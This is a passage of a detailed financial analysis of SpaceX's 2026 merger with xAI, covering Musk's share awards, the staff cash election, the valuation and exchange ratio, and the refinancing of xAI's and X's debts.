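The new shares have the same 12 valuation targets, now measured by market capitalisation. SpaceX must also meet a much harder condition by completing data centres away from Earth that can deliver "100 terawatts of compute per year", and Musk must still work for the company. At the end of March, SpaceX judged the data-centre goal improbable and had recorded no cost for the new conditions. It valued the shares at between $91.47 and $95.92 each, or about $28 billion in all, without accounting for the chance of missing the data-centre goal.

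Musk had already earned the $2.65 billion, and the exchange put it at risk again. In return, he can vote the new shares immediately, whether or not they ever vest. The 25.2 million Class A shares they replaced had one vote each, while the new shares carry about 3 billion votes in total. That is nearly 5% of all the votes in SpaceX, and half as many votes as all the Class B shares issued in the merger.

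The merger also led SpaceX to adjust the separate award of 1 billion restricted Class B shares that it had granted Musk on 13 January. The award's market-value targets now run from $500 billion to $7.5 trillion, and none of the shares vest until SpaceX establishes a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars. Musk can also vote these shares before they vest.

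## Who could take $75.46 in cash, and how did that choice turn out?

Current and former staff of xAI and its subsidiaries could take $75.46 in cash for each share they owned outright, but Musk and outside investors could not. SpaceX paid $2.413 billion to those who chose cash. Holders who took SpaceX stock have done better so far. At $134 a SpaceX share in early December 2026, the stock they received for one xAI share was worth about $96. But when they could first sell, in August, it was worth only about $2 more than the cash.

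### Who was eligible

According to Wang's source, only executives could take cash, while the staff email limited the choice to current and former employees of xAI and X. The merger agreement that SpaceX filed gives the choice to any "Service Provider", which also includes contractors, consultants, directors and other individuals who had worked for xAI or a subsidiary. X was a subsidiary by then, so its staff qualified. The definition excludes Musk and the Elon Musk Revocable Trust. SpaceX's later accounts use the term "eligible service provider" for the same group.

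Even an eligible person could not turn every holding into cash:

| Holding | Cash available |
|---|---|
| Class A common, Class B common and Series A preferred shares | $75.46 a share |
| Stock units vested before the deadline | $75.46 a unit |
| Options vested before the deadline | $75.46 less the exercise price |
| Restricted shares, unvested stock units and unvested options | none |
| Series B, C, D and E preferred shares | none |
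| Limited Voting common shares | none |

An engineer who had also invested in one of xAI's later funding rounds therefore had to take SpaceX stock for those shares. Among the preferred shares, only Series A qualified for cash, and a staff member who had bought it at the original price of $1 could cash out at 75 times what they paid.

Staff chose through an online system that opened after the merger and closed at 6 p.m. Pacific time on 27 February. They could take cash for all or part of their eligible holdings and change their minds until the deadline. Anyone who did nothing kept stock. Awards that vested between the merger and the deadline also qualified for cash.

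The election terms set no cap on the cash, per person or in total, so SpaceX could not know the total cost until the deadline passed. They also set no minimum holding period. SpaceX had been stricter in its own buybacks. In early 2025, for example, it bought only shares that the seller had held for more than six months.

### What SpaceX paid

The $2,413 million was about 1% of the value of the deal. SpaceX's accounts for the March quarter record it as a share repurchase, as if staff had received SpaceX stock and sold it straight back. The accounts therefore give a number of shares as well as a sum of money, and the two do not match:

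- **The text of the accounts** gives 25.4 million post-split shares, which works out at $95 each.
- **The merger price** of $105.32 implies 22.9 million shares for the same money.
- **A table of share movements by class** shows 3 million Class A and 20 million Class B shares, or 23 million in all.

The table and the merger price agree within rounding, so 22.9 million is probably the right number of shares for the cash paid.

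Cashed-out options are unlikely to explain the larger count. They would lower the average payment, because an option covers a whole share but its holder received only the difference between $75.46 and the exercise price. At the full merger price, 25.4 million shares would have cost about $262 million more than SpaceX paid. Even allowing for rounding, the table could include only about 3.4 million options in addition to the repurchased shares, and their exercise prices would have had to average at least $55 per xAI share. Investors had paid only $36.56 per preferred share in Series D, so few vested options are likely to have had exercise prices that high.

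Two other explanations fit better, though both are guesses. The 25.4 million may count shares before tax withholding, while the cash and the table show what remained afterwards. Or SpaceX may have converted the cash into shares at an accounting value of about $95 instead of the merger price. It valued Musk's new restricted shares that quarter at up to $95.92 each. The second-quarter results release (SpaceX, 2026) gives cash flows only as totals and does not mention the cash election, so it cannot confirm either explanation.

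In the table, Class B shares made up about 20 million of the 23 million, or roughly $2.1 billion of the cash. They correspond to xAI's Series A preferred and Class B common stock. The accounts do not list the sellers, but founders and early employees usually hold this kind of stock. Wang's source may therefore have been roughly right about who received most of the money, despite being wrong about who was eligible.

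### Why cash could make sense in February

SpaceX shares had no public market in February. Holders depended largely on sales that the company arranged or allowed, such as the insider sale that had valued SpaceX at $800 billion. SpaceX also bought back shares from other holders in the March quarter, but holders could not count on another chance to sell. The press already expected a stock market listing, but SpaceX had not set a price. Companies going public also usually impose a lock-up, a period when holders cannot sell. The merger cash came at a known price, and the payments for stock units were due by 15 March.

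Staff also had reason to question the merger price, because Musk controlled both companies that set it. The cash offer let staff sell at that price without finding an outside buyer who would pay it.

Many employees also depended too heavily on one company. An xAI engineer's salary, unvested awards and savings could all be tied to SpaceX after the merger. An engineer with 20,000 vested xAI shares, worth about $1.5 million at the cash price, could have sold half for $754,600 before tax and put the money into a house or other investments. The other half would have become 1,433 pre-split SpaceX shares. The engineer would have given up some possible gain but lost less if SpaceX did badly.

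The tax effect depended on the type of holding. If the merger qualified as a tax-free reorganisation, holders who swapped ordinary xAI shares for SpaceX stock could generally defer tax on their gain, while those who took cash owed it sooner. This was a reason to choose stock, especially for early holders whose shares had cost them very little.

Vested stock units were different because American tax law treats their value as pay when the employer delivers it, whether in cash or shares. Suppose an employee had 10,000 vested units, worth $754,600, and faced a combined tax rate of 40%. (The rate is only for illustration.) The tax would be $301,840:

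- **Taking cash** would leave $452,760.
- **Taking stock and paying the tax in shares** would use up about 573 of the 1,433 pre-split SpaceX shares.
- **Taking stock and paying the tax in cash** would preserve all 1,433 shares, but the employee would need $301,840 by 25 February.

That tax deadline fell two days before the cash election closed, so employees could not rely on money from the election to pay the tax on units they kept as stock.

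### How the choice turned out

After the May split, one xAI share corresponded to 0.7165 of a SpaceX share. Cash and stock were therefore worth the same when a SpaceX share cost

$75.46 ÷ 0.7165 = $105.32

which is the merger price. Above that price, keeping the stock was better. The table compares the two choices before tax:

| Date in 2026 | SpaceX share price | Stock received for one xAI share | Compared with $75.46 in cash |
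|---|---|---|---|
| 11 June, offering price | $135.00 | $96.73 | +28% |
| 12 June, first day's close | $160.95 | $115.32 | +53% |
| Mid-June, highest price | $225.64 | $161.67 | +114% |
| 4 August, close | $125.33 | $89.80 | +19% |
| 5 August, close | $108.27 | $77.58 | +3% |
| 27 November | $127.44 | $91.31 | +21% |
| 7 December, before the market opened | $134.00 | $96.01 | +27% |

Staff could not sell at the June prices because of the lock-up. Employees and other insiders could first sell on 6 August, according to Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026). Releasing their shares more than doubled the number available for trading.

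The timing was poor for sellers. The shares fell 13.6% to $108.27 on 5 August, the day after SpaceX published its first quarterly results as a listed company, according to The Primer Desk (2026). On the eve of the first share release, the stock received for one xAI share was worth only $2.12 more than the cash. Deposited at 4% a year in mid-March, the $75.46 would have grown to about $76.65 by then, cutting the difference to less than a dollar.

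Heavy spending on AI may have contributed to the fall. SpaceX's quarterly revenue of $7.8 billion beat forecasts, but its AI business alone spent $15.8 billion on capital projects. Michigan Public linked the stock's swings to investors' nervousness about such large investments in AI. By taking SpaceX shares, xAI staff had gained a stake in rockets and satellites but were still exposed to the cost of building xAI's data centres.

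August was only the first stage of the release. PitchBook's *Q2 2026 SpaceX Update* (2026) estimated that the tradable portion of SpaceX's shares would rise from about 4% at listing to almost 40% by day 180, around 9 December. Some holders may therefore have had to keep part of their stock well beyond August. PitchBook also expected the small number of tradable shares to cause price swings of 20% to 30%.

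The price had recovered by the autumn but remained volatile. Google's stock page showed $156.76 in mid-October. The price was down to $127.44 on 27 November, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27* (2026). On 7 December the shares traded at $134 before the market opened, according to EconoTimes' *SPCX Pares Premarket Gain to 1.51% After Reaching $137.17* (2026). That was slightly below the offering price but 27% above the break-even price.

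Options gave a larger percentage gain. An employee with 10,000 vested xAI options at an exercise price of $20 could have taken $554,600 in cash before tax. If the employee kept the options, they became 7,165 SpaceX options with a paper gain of about $576,000 at the 5 August close and $760,000 at $134 a share. The employee could also wait to decide whether to exercise them, within the limits of the option terms, and did not have to buy shares if the price fell below the exercise price.

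Together, the holders who chose cash gave up 22.9 million SpaceX shares. At $134 each, those shares would have been worth about $3.07 billion, or $657 million more than the cash they received. At the 5 August close, the difference was only about $68 million. SpaceX's remaining shareholders benefited from the later rise because the company retired the shares it had bought at $105.32. In June it sold new shares to the public at $135.

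## How were the two companies valued, and who gained from the ratio?

The merger valued SpaceX at 25% above the price in its December share sale but kept xAI at the price of its latest funding round. xAI holders therefore received a fifth fewer SpaceX shares than they would have at SpaceX's December price. By that measure, the ratio favoured SpaceX's existing shareholders, though a comparison of revenues suggests it favoured xAI's. Musk owned similar percentages of both companies, so he had little to gain or lose from the ratio itself.

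### The share counts behind the totals

Dividing each headline value by its price per share gives the number of shares it covers:

- $1 trillion ÷ $526.59 = 1.90 billion SpaceX shares, pre-split
- $250 billion ÷ $75.46 = 3.31 billion xAI shares

(An early story in Fortune (2026) attached the $526.59 to xAI's shares. At that price xAI would have been worth about $1.7 trillion.)

The two totals came from people who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously, but the share counts in SpaceX's June prospectus support them. The prospectus combines both companies' common stock, so xAI's part has to come out first. What remains at the end of 2025 is:

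| SpaceX alone, post-split | Shares |
|---|---|
| Common shares | about 2,255 million |
| Preferred shares, each converting into 50 common | about 6,740 million |
| Options | about 474 million |
| Stock units | about 50 million |
| Total | about 9,520 million |

SpaceX had 1.90 billion pre-split shares on a fully diluted basis, worth almost exactly $1 trillion at the merger price. The $1 trillion valuation is therefore fully diluted, like xAI's $250 billion. It leaves out the 1 billion post-split restricted shares that Musk was granted in January and may never earn, which would add about $105 billion.

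xAI's own fully diluted count came to $252 billion, but it included the shares that SpaceX already owned. Without them it falls to $248 billion.

### SpaceX's price rose by a quarter

SpaceX had aimed for $421 a share in its December sale, according to The Decoder. That price, equal to $84.20 after the split, matches the reported $800 billion valuation on the same 1.90 billion pre-split shares. The merger price of $526.59 was 25% higher than the $421 target.

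The accounts also fit the December price. They show a total paper gain of $37.2 billion on outstanding options at the end of 2025, which implies an average share value of about $85 after the split. The small excess over $84.20 probably comes from xAI's options, which the same table includes at their converted value.

The merger price for SpaceX shares was two and a half times their appraised value less than four months earlier. When the company granted staff options in 2025, outside appraisers valued its non-voting shares at $37.00 in May and $42.40 in October, both post-split. The October figure is $212 pre-split, or about $400 billion for the whole company. Appraisals for staff options can be conservative, but SpaceX also paid an average of about $37 a share when it bought back stock from employees in 2025.

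For accounting purposes, SpaceX valued Musk's January 2026 award at up to $95.92 a post-split share, which is above the December price and 9% below the merger price. That is probably close to what SpaceX then considered an ordinary share to be worth, because the company had already passed the award's lowest market-value target and the accounting leaves out the chance of missing the Mars goal.

The merger priced SpaceX at $526.59 a share, 25% more than in December, and no outside buyer had to accept that increase first. Investors might reasonably have paid more by February because a stock market listing was approaching, but the companies did not publish their reasons for choosing that price. Because the totals are round, the companies may have settled on $1 trillion for SpaceX and $250 billion for xAI first, then worked out the share prices.

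### xAI's price did not move

The prospectus gives $75.46, the same as the cash price, as the original price of xAI's Series E preferred shares. xAI had sold 179.2 million of them for $13.5 billion by the end of December. In the first quarter of 2026 it raised another $5.869 billion from about 78 million preferred shares, an average of roughly $75.24 each. Rounding of the share count to the nearest million is enough to explain the difference from $75.46.

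Tesla's investment confirms the price more exactly, because $2 billion at $75.46 a share accounts for its SpaceX holding to the last share.

Press reports gave two valuations for xAI around the time of the deal, $230 billion and $250 billion. They make sense as "pre-money" and "post-money" valuations, the company's values before and after the Series E money arrived. If a company worth $230 billion sells $20 billion of new shares, it has $20 billion more in cash and is worth $250 billion, but the price of each share stays the same.

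The share counts show that the apparent rise in xAI's value from $230 billion to $250 billion came from new cash, not a higher share price. At the end of 2025, xAI had authorised 265.0 million Series E shares, enough to raise $20.0 billion at $75.46 each. By 30 January it had exceeded that number, with about 254 million shares issued and another 35 million promised, for a total of $21.8 billion. Without the Series E shares, the fully diluted count is 3.05 billion shares, worth $230 billion at the same price.

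Outside investors had paid $75.46 a share for xAI only weeks before, so that price was better tested than SpaceX's $526.59. But they bought preferred shares, and the $250 billion total applies the same price to common shares, which had no liquidation preference. That probably overstates xAI's value somewhat, although preferred holders' claims totaled only about 15% of the $250 billion.

An earlier purchase suggests that buyers did not always pay less for common stock than for preferred. In 2025 SpaceX or xAI bought 11.8 million xAI common shares from one holder for $600 million. If the accounts count those shares on a converted basis, as they do elsewhere, the price was about $36.40 per original xAI share. Investors in the Series D round had paid $36.56 per preferred share.

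### The ratio at earlier prices

By the end of December both $421 and $75.46 were current prices, so they give a fair comparison from just before the merger. The ratio would have been

$75.46 ÷ $421 = 0.179

instead of 0.1433. A holder of 1,000 xAI shares would have received 180 pre-split SpaceX shares after rounding up, compared with the actual 144. All xAI holders together would have owned 23.8% of the combined company instead of 20%.

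The same calculation works for earlier in 2025, using the appraised values for SpaceX and the Series D price for xAI:

| Period | SpaceX share, pre-split | xAI share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to October 2025 | $185 to $212 | $36.56 | 0.198 to 0.172 |
| End of December 2025 | $421 | $75.46 | 0.179 |
| Merger | $526.59 | $75.46 | 0.1433 |

Both prices roughly doubled between October and December, so the ratio hardly changed. It fell in the merger because only SpaceX's price went up.

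The first row is only a rough guide, because the 2025 appraisals covered SpaceX's common stock while the xAI prices came from preferred shares. But all of these earlier prices would have produced a ratio higher than 0.1433.

### Why only the relative value matters

In a share exchange, the two groups of owners pool their companies and divide the result. Doubling both valuations would have doubled the merger's reported size, but each xAI share would still have become 0.1433 of a SpaceX share, and xAI holders would still have owned 20% of the combined company. The fairness of the deal therefore depends on whether xAI was really worth a quarter as much as SpaceX, and the reported size is of little help in judging that.

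Suppose SpaceX was truly worth *S* and xAI *X*. xAI holders gave up *X* and received a fifth of the combined company, so their gain was

0.2 × (*S* + *X*) − *X* = 0.2*S* − 0.8*X*

This is zero when *X* is a quarter of *S*. xAI's holders gained at the expense of SpaceX's if xAI was worth less than that, and lost if it was worth more. The formula assumes that the merger neither created nor destroyed value.

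Here are the results for several pairs of values:

| Assumption | SpaceX | xAI | Fair ratio | Effect of using 0.1433 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merger values | $1,000 billion | $250 billion | 0.143 | neither side gains |
| Both worth half as much | $500 billion | $125 billion | 0.143 | neither side gains |
| December prices | $800 billion | $250 billion | 0.179 | SpaceX holders gain $40 billion |
| Same value per dollar of revenue | $1,000 billion | $207 billion | 0.119 | xAI holders gain $34 billion |
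| xAI at its Series D price | $1,000 billion | $121 billion | 0.069 | xAI holders gain $103 billion |
| xAI worth nothing | $1,000 billion | $0 | 0 | xAI holders gain $200 billion |

At December prices, the $40 billion would have raised the value of each SpaceX share by 5%, to about $442 pre-split. The stock received for one xAI share would have been worth about $63, or 16% less than the Series E price. The percentage loss for xAI shareholders is larger than the percentage gain for SpaceX shareholders because xAI was the smaller company.

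The Series D row is unfavorable to xAI because it combines an old price for xAI with the newest price for SpaceX. It is useful mainly for showing the result if the Series E investors had paid twice what xAI was worth.

### Revenue and profit

The two companies looked very different in their 2025 accounts:

| 2025 | Rockets | Starlink | SpaceX before the merger | xAI, including X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
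| Revenue | $4.09 billion | $11.39 billion | $15.47 billion | $3.20 billion |
| Growth from 2024 | 8% | 50% | 36% | 22% |
| Operating result | −$0.66 billion | +$4.42 billion | +$3.77 billion | −$6.36 billion |
| Merger value | | | $1,000 billion | $250 billion |
| Value ÷ revenue | | | 65 | 78 |

xAI received the higher price for each dollar of revenue even though it was growing more slowly and losing money. Its multiple would rise further if the calculation included its debt. SpaceX's price was also extreme, at about 265 times its 2025 operating profit.

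xAI's total revenue hides two businesses moving in opposite directions. In the first quarter of 2026 its advertising revenue, which comes from X, fell 23% from a year earlier to $343 million. Revenue from AI products and infrastructure rose 67% to $475 million. A buyer who cared only about AI could therefore justify a higher multiple than the 22% growth rate suggests. But costs were rising faster, and the quarterly operating loss grew from $936 million to $2,469 million.

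Past revenue is a weak guide to the value of companies like these. Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, argues that SpaceX's value depends more on the story of how its businesses will develop than on its current figures. That applies even more to xAI, whose investors were paying for data centres and models that had barely begun to earn money.

### Independent valuations

Outside analysts published detailed estimates in June, once they could use the prospectus. These estimates are for the combined company, so they are a more direct check on the $1.25 trillion total than on the ratio.

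*When Unicorns Fly* (2026), by the investment research firm Morningstar, valued SpaceX at $780 billion. It used discounted cash flow, which forecasts the cash each business will produce and converts it into today's money. The estimate is 38% below the merger total. Morningstar puts the gap at 48% because it assumes a private valuation of about $1.5 trillion for SpaceX.

For the AI business, the analysts modelled three outcomes for data centres in orbit. In the most optimistic, the technology works and SpaceX eventually supplies about a fifth of the world's AI computing capacity. In the most likely, it supplies about 4%. In the worst, orbital computing fails after SpaceX spends tens of billions of dollars on it, and the company relies instead on its data centres on the ground. The forecast excludes Russia and China.

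Morningstar's central estimate, which weighted the outcomes by their probability, was $63 a post-split share. At that price, the stock received for one xAI share would be worth about $45, compared with the $75.46 that staff could take in cash. Morningstar's *Why We Think the SpaceX IPO Is Overvalued* gave the optimistic outcome, worth $154 a share, a 7% chance. After SpaceX agreed to buy the AI coding company Cursor with $60 billion of new shares, Morningstar's *SpaceX* lowered the central estimate to $62 and raised the optimistic one to $169.

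Damodaran was less pessimistic. He valued SpaceX at about $1.3 trillion, below the $1.77 trillion at which it was offering its shares, and attributed the gap mainly to the AI business (Herald Business' *Gap stems from AI unit valuation*). His estimate is close to February's $1.25 trillion, but the two are only loosely comparable because by June SpaceX had signed new contracts and was about to raise $75 billion.

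Morningstar (2026) attributes about $40 of the $63 a share to rockets and Starlink, which leaves about $23, or 37%, for AI and anything else. If these figures are taken literally, xAI's holders contributed more than the 20% they received, which would make the merger a good bargain for SpaceX's shareholders.

Much of that $23 depends on orbital data centres, which need SpaceX's Starship rocket and its experience of building satellites. SpaceX might have built the data centres without buying xAI, so not all of the $23 should be credited to xAI. Morningstar also warns that the AI business "poses a material threat of value destruction". This warning is compatible with the $23, because an uncertain project can have a positive average value and still lose a great deal of money in its worst outcomes.

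### Was the merger a rescue?

Critics say that SpaceX, a strong company, rescued xAI, a weak one, because Musk controlled both. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) made this case two days after the deal closed. It contrasted SpaceX, which has few serious competitors, with xAI, which was in debt, short of revenue, and facing regulators and well-funded rivals. Musk had combined his companies before. Tesla used its stock to buy his solar company SolarCity in 2016, as KSL's version of the Reuters story notes, and xAI bought X in 2025.

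The article also says that much of xAI's revenue came from Musk's other businesses. The prospectus does not support this for Tesla, which provided only about $6 million of the $3.2 billion in 2025, including advertising on X. Sales between SpaceX, xAI and X are harder to judge because the combined accounts leave them out.

xAI certainly needed a lot of money. Its 2025 operating loss was about $1.7 billion before depreciation and stock awards, neither of which uses up cash. Adding $12.7 billion of capital spending brings its cash needs to roughly $14.5 billion, before interest. In the first quarter of 2026 the same calculation gives $8.3 billion in three months. At that rate, the entire Series E round would have lasted about eight months.

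The merger also helped xAI's lenders. In March SpaceX took out a loan at no more than 1.75 percentage points above a benchmark rate and used it to repay debts of xAI and X, including xAI notes that carried 12.5% interest. The lenders got their money back early, plus prepayment penalties, and no longer had to worry about whether xAI could keep raising cash.

Still, xAI was not about to fail when SpaceX bought it. Investors had put about $19 billion into Series E by the end of January and promised more, all at the price the merger used. A company in immediate distress would normally have to accept a lower price. The lower ratio also weighs against the idea of a bailout for xAI's shareholders, since it gave them a smaller share of the combined company than December's prices would have.

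The stronger criticism is that, whatever price SpaceX's shareholders paid, they took on an AI business that would need far more capital in the years after the merger. Morningstar does not consider Grok a leading model and sees little sign that users stay loyal to any one AI product. Its analysts also doubt that X can earn enough to justify the money invested in it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *SpaceX may be the biggest IPO ever*).

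### The case for combining them

Defenders of the merger argue first that a larger group could borrow more cheaply and sell shares to the public. The June offering raised $75 billion, which helped xAI more than Starlink's profits could. By the same rough cash measure, Starlink produced about $3.0 billion more than it spent in 2025, but the rocket business used $3.2 billion. SpaceX therefore had no large surplus to pass on, and most of the money for xAI had to come from lenders and new shareholders.

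The second argument is Musk's plan for computing in orbit, where satellites could draw on almost constant sunlight. SpaceX launched 83% of the mass sent into orbit in 2025, and Morningstar considers it the company best placed to try this. Without merging, xAI could have paid SpaceX to launch its satellites, as other customers do, but two companies with different shareholders would then have had to agree on how to divide the costs and profits of an unproven business.

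xAI's existing data centres have provided the best evidence for the defenders so far. In May SpaceX agreed to lease computing capacity to Anthropic, which makes the rival Claude models, for $1.25 billion a month. At the full rate that is $15 billion a year, nearly five times xAI's entire revenue in 2025. The contract runs to May 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice. It also suggests that xAI's computers may be worth more than its own models, since a competitor is paying to use them. SpaceX signed the contract three months after the merger, so it cannot show that $250 billion was the right price on the information available in February.

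Defenders can also cite the June offering price, which was 28% above the merger price. Investors were evidently willing to pay more for the combined company than its owners had said it was worth. But the higher price benefited former SpaceX and xAI holders in the same proportion, and it doesn't show what either business was worth separately. Without xAI, SpaceX might have sold its shares at a higher or lower price.

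### Musk's interest on each side

Musk owned about 42% of SpaceX and 49% of xAI before the merger, according to Forbes estimates reported by NewsX. Afterwards he owned about 43% of the combined company, a stake worth $542 billion at the merger values (Nairametrics (2026)). The prospectus supports the 43% figure, since his shares and exercisable options on 1 May, excluding his performance awards, come to about that share of the fully diluted total.

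Forbes calculated that the deal made Musk $84 billion richer. He owned 42% of SpaceX, and the whole gain came from raising its valuation by $200 billion. His xAI stake stayed at about $122 billion because xAI's price did not change. The gain was on paper, and SpaceX could have set the same higher price for its shares without buying xAI.

The ratio mattered much less to Musk. If it shifted $1 from SpaceX's holders to xAI's, he gained 49 cents as an xAI holder and lost 42 cents as a SpaceX holder, for a net gain of 7 cents. At December prices, the ratio cost xAI holders $40 billion, but Musk's net loss was only about $2.8 billion. Even if xAI had been worth nothing, so that the ratio transferred $200 billion to its holders, his net gain would have been only $14 billion. Both amounts are small compared with his total stake.

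Other investors were more exposed. Someone who owned only SpaceX shares bore the full cost of any overpayment, and someone who owned only xAI shares bore the full cost of any underpayment. The merger also changed who would pay for xAI's future losses and who would benefit from its profits:

| | Share of xAI before | Share of SpaceX before | Share of both after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 49% | 42% | 43% |
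| Other SpaceX holders | almost none | 58% | 46% |
| Other xAI holders | 51% | none | 10% |

The merger reduced Musk's exposure to xAI only slightly. It mainly shifted exposure from xAI's outside investors to SpaceX's. xAI's outside investors would have borne 51 cents of each dollar the company lost. After the merger they bore 10 cents, and they also received a tenth of Starlink and the rocket business. SpaceX's outside investors went from bearing almost none of xAI's losses to bearing 46 cents of each dollar, and would receive the same share of any profit. The change was smaller for the many investors who held both stocks.

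Musk's xAI performance award gave him little reason to push for a slightly higher price, since xAI had already passed the first valuation target and the next was $313 billion. He may have gained more from his stock purchases. During 2025 his trust bought $1.42 billion of common stock from current and former employees. The accounts do not show which company's stock it bought or at what price, but shares in both companies rose sharply that year.

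## How much did SpaceX pay in total?

SpaceX paid about $236 billion for xAI at the merger price, nearly all of it in new shares. The reported $250 billion is higher mainly because it includes xAI shares that SpaceX already owned and staff awards that had not yet become shares. SpaceX also took on about $22 billion of debt. Its accounts do not record a purchase price for xAI because Musk controlled both companies.

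### The new shares

SpaceX's June prospectus gives the payment as 1.6 billion Class A and 608.4 million Class B shares, both post-split. At about $105.32 each they come to $233 billion, but rounding the Class A figure to the nearest 100 million leaves a margin of about $5 billion either way. A note to the 2025 accounts in the same document gives a more exact pre-split count:

| | Pre-split | Post-split | Value at the merger price |
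|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 321.7 million | 1,608.5 million | $169.4 billion |
| Class B | 121.7 million | 608.4 million | $64.1 billion |
| Total | 443.4 million | 2,216.9 million | $233.5 billion |

The main remaining doubt concerns Tesla's 19.0 million post-split shares. The prospectus includes them in the 1.6 billion, but the note describes them separately, so the 321.7 million may leave them out. Tesla also paid $2 billion in cash for them, so strictly SpaceX sold those shares rather than exchanging them for existing xAI stock. Either way, they change the total by less than 1%.

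### The cash

SpaceX calls the shares "partial consideration" because some xAI staff took cash. In its accounts for the March quarter, it treats that cash as a share buyback, so the 2.2 billion shares may include some that SpaceX then bought back. If they do, adding the cash to the value of the shares would count part of the payment twice.

The total number of shares SpaceX issued seems to leave out the shares of people who chose cash, so the stock and cash parts of the payment can be added together. If every holder had taken stock, xAI's high-vote shares would have become about 626 million post-split Class B shares. SpaceX issued 608.4 million, about 18 million fewer, and the March accounts show a buyback of about 20 million. Vested options and stock units could explain the small difference between 18 million and 20 million.

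The prospectus gives two figures for the cash SpaceX paid. The March accounts give $2,413 million, which matches the cash-flow statement. The note to the 2025 accounts gives $2,947 million. SpaceX does not explain the $534 million difference. The higher figure may include payments for options and stock units that the company recorded elsewhere, or be an earlier estimate.

Cash was 1.0% of the payment by the lower figure and 1.2% by the higher one, so calling the deal "all-stock" is very nearly accurate. Tesla's $2 billion also offset most of the money that went to staff.

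### From $236 billion to $250 billion

xAI's fully diluted value of $252 billion, which the reported $250 billion rounds, breaks down roughly as follows:

| Part of xAI's fully diluted value | At the merger price |
|---|---|
| New SpaceX shares | $233.5 billion |
| Cash to staff | $2.4 to $2.9 billion |
| xAI shares that SpaceX already owned and cancelled | $4.1 billion |
| Options and stock units still outstanding in June | about $4.3 billion |
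| Not accounted for | about $7 to $8 billion |
| Total | $252 billion |

The figure for options and stock units comes from SpaceX's *Form S-8 Registration Statement* (2026), which registered shares for its employee stock plans on 12 June. At that date, the plans inherited from xAI and X covered 5.9 million options and 34.6 million stock units, adjusted for the stock split. The $4.3 billion slightly overstates their value because option holders must pay the exercise price. Some of the units may also have been granted after the merger.

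xAI's awards had been worth about twice as much in late January, again before exercise prices. By June some had vested or gone for cash, and others had probably lapsed when people left. This may explain much of the missing $7 billion to $8 billion. Another candidate is Musk's first performance payment from xAI, worth $2.65 billion in SpaceX shares, which SpaceX cancelled in March. The documents do not show whether the merger totals include it.

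The better figure for what SpaceX paid is $236 billion, because unvested awards are partly pay for work that staff still had to do, and SpaceX gave nothing for the xAI shares it already held.

### The debts of X and xAI

SpaceX paid for xAI's equity in shares and cash, and also took on its debts. Much of that debt dated from Musk's $44 billion purchase of Twitter, which left a group of banks led by Morgan Stanley holding $13 billion of loans. The banks sold those loans to investors in early 2025, and xAI borrowed another $5 billion that June, according to Outlook Business' *SpaceX Sells $25 Bn Bonds to Refinance Elon Musk's X, xAI Debt*.

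At the end of 2025 the combined accounts showed these debts:

| Debt | Principal | Interest rate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| X term loan B-1 | $6,504 million | benchmark plus 6.5 points | repaid 2 March |
| X term loan B-3 | $5,966 million | 9.5% | repaid 2 March |
| xAI fixed-rate loan | $995 million | 12.5% | repaid 2 March |
| xAI floating-rate loan | $995 million | benchmark plus 7.25 points | repaid 2 March |
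| xAI secured notes | $3,000 million | 12.5% | repaid 5 March |
| Old Twitter notes due 2027 and 2030 | $27 million | 3.875% and 5% | kept |
| Other financings | $4,562 million | 5.5% on average | kept |
| Total | $22,049 million | | |

Nearly all of the "other financings" came from Valor Equity Partners, Gracias's firm. An xAI subsidiary sold computing equipment to Valor and leased it back. Accounting rules treat this as a loan secured by the equipment, because the subsidiary in effect kept control of it. A second, similar deal in January 2026 added $5.4 billion of debt.

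SpaceX had borrowed very little itself and had drawn nothing on its $1.5 billion credit line. But the terms of that line limited how much debt SpaceX's subsidiaries could carry, and xAI's borrowings put SpaceX in technical default on the day the merger closed. The banks waived the breach on 2 March.

### The $20 billion bridge loan

On the same day, Morgan Stanley told lenders to X and xAI that they would be repaid in full, about $17.5 billion. The lenders did not learn where the money was coming from, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s X, xAI to Repay $17.5 Billion Debt as SpaceX IPO Nears* (2026). The source became public in April, when Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX refinanced debt with stopgap $20 billion loan before IPO filing* (2026) described a bridge loan, a short-term loan meant to be replaced by longer-term funding.

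The merger had kept xAI's debts inside a subsidiary, away from the parent company. The bridge loan partly undid that separation, because SpaceX was the borrower and X Corp. and two xAI companies guaranteed the loan. In return, the group paid a much lower interest rate, 4.58% a year at the end of March.

Paying off the old debt early was expensive:

- **Principal:** $17,460 million
- **Prepayment penalties:** $1,163 million
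- **Accrued interest:** about $280 million
- **Total paid:** $18,905 million

The penalties on the xAI notes alone were $518 million, or 17% of the amount borrowed. SpaceX recorded a loss of $1,526 million on the refinancing. Most of the loss beyond the penalties came from old loan fees that SpaceX had not yet recorded as an expense.

At the bridge loan's rates, refinancing the five debts saved nearly $1 billion a year, which could cover the penalties in about 14 months.

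SpaceX did not keep the $20 billion bridge loan until it came due in March 2028. Axios' *After $86 billion IPO, SpaceX to borrow $20 billion* (2026) reported in June that the company planned to replace the loan with bonds. (The $86 billion apparently includes extra shares that the underwriters had an option to sell on top of the $75 billion offering.) Outlook Business reports that SpaceX ended up selling $25 billion of bonds at rates from 5.35% to 6.65%. Those rates are higher than the bridge loan's but well below the 9.5% to 12.5% on the old fixed-rate debt.

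### xAI's enterprise value

xAI's enterprise value is its $250 billion equity value plus its debt, minus its cash. The debt at the end of 2025 was about $22 billion. The cash is harder to establish, because SpaceX published only a combined figure of $24.7 billion for itself and xAI. The possible range is:

| xAI's share of the cash | Enterprise value |
|---|---|
| None | $272 billion |
| Half | $260 billion |
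| All | $247 billion |

A reasonable estimate is that SpaceX paid about $260 billion in total. xAI probably held a good part of the cash, since Series E investors had paid in $13.5 billion by the end of December, but it was also spending quickly.

Calculating the exact total would require xAI's own balance sheet for 2 February, which the prospectus does not include. In the weeks before the merger, the second Valor deal added substantially to xAI's debt, and further Series E payments added substantially to its cash. The year-end cash already included most of the $20 billion round, although Bloomberg dates the whole round to January, so adding the full amount would count most of it twice. The group also had $1.2 billion of finance leases, which the accounts do not divide between the two companies.

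### Why the accounts do not show $250 billion

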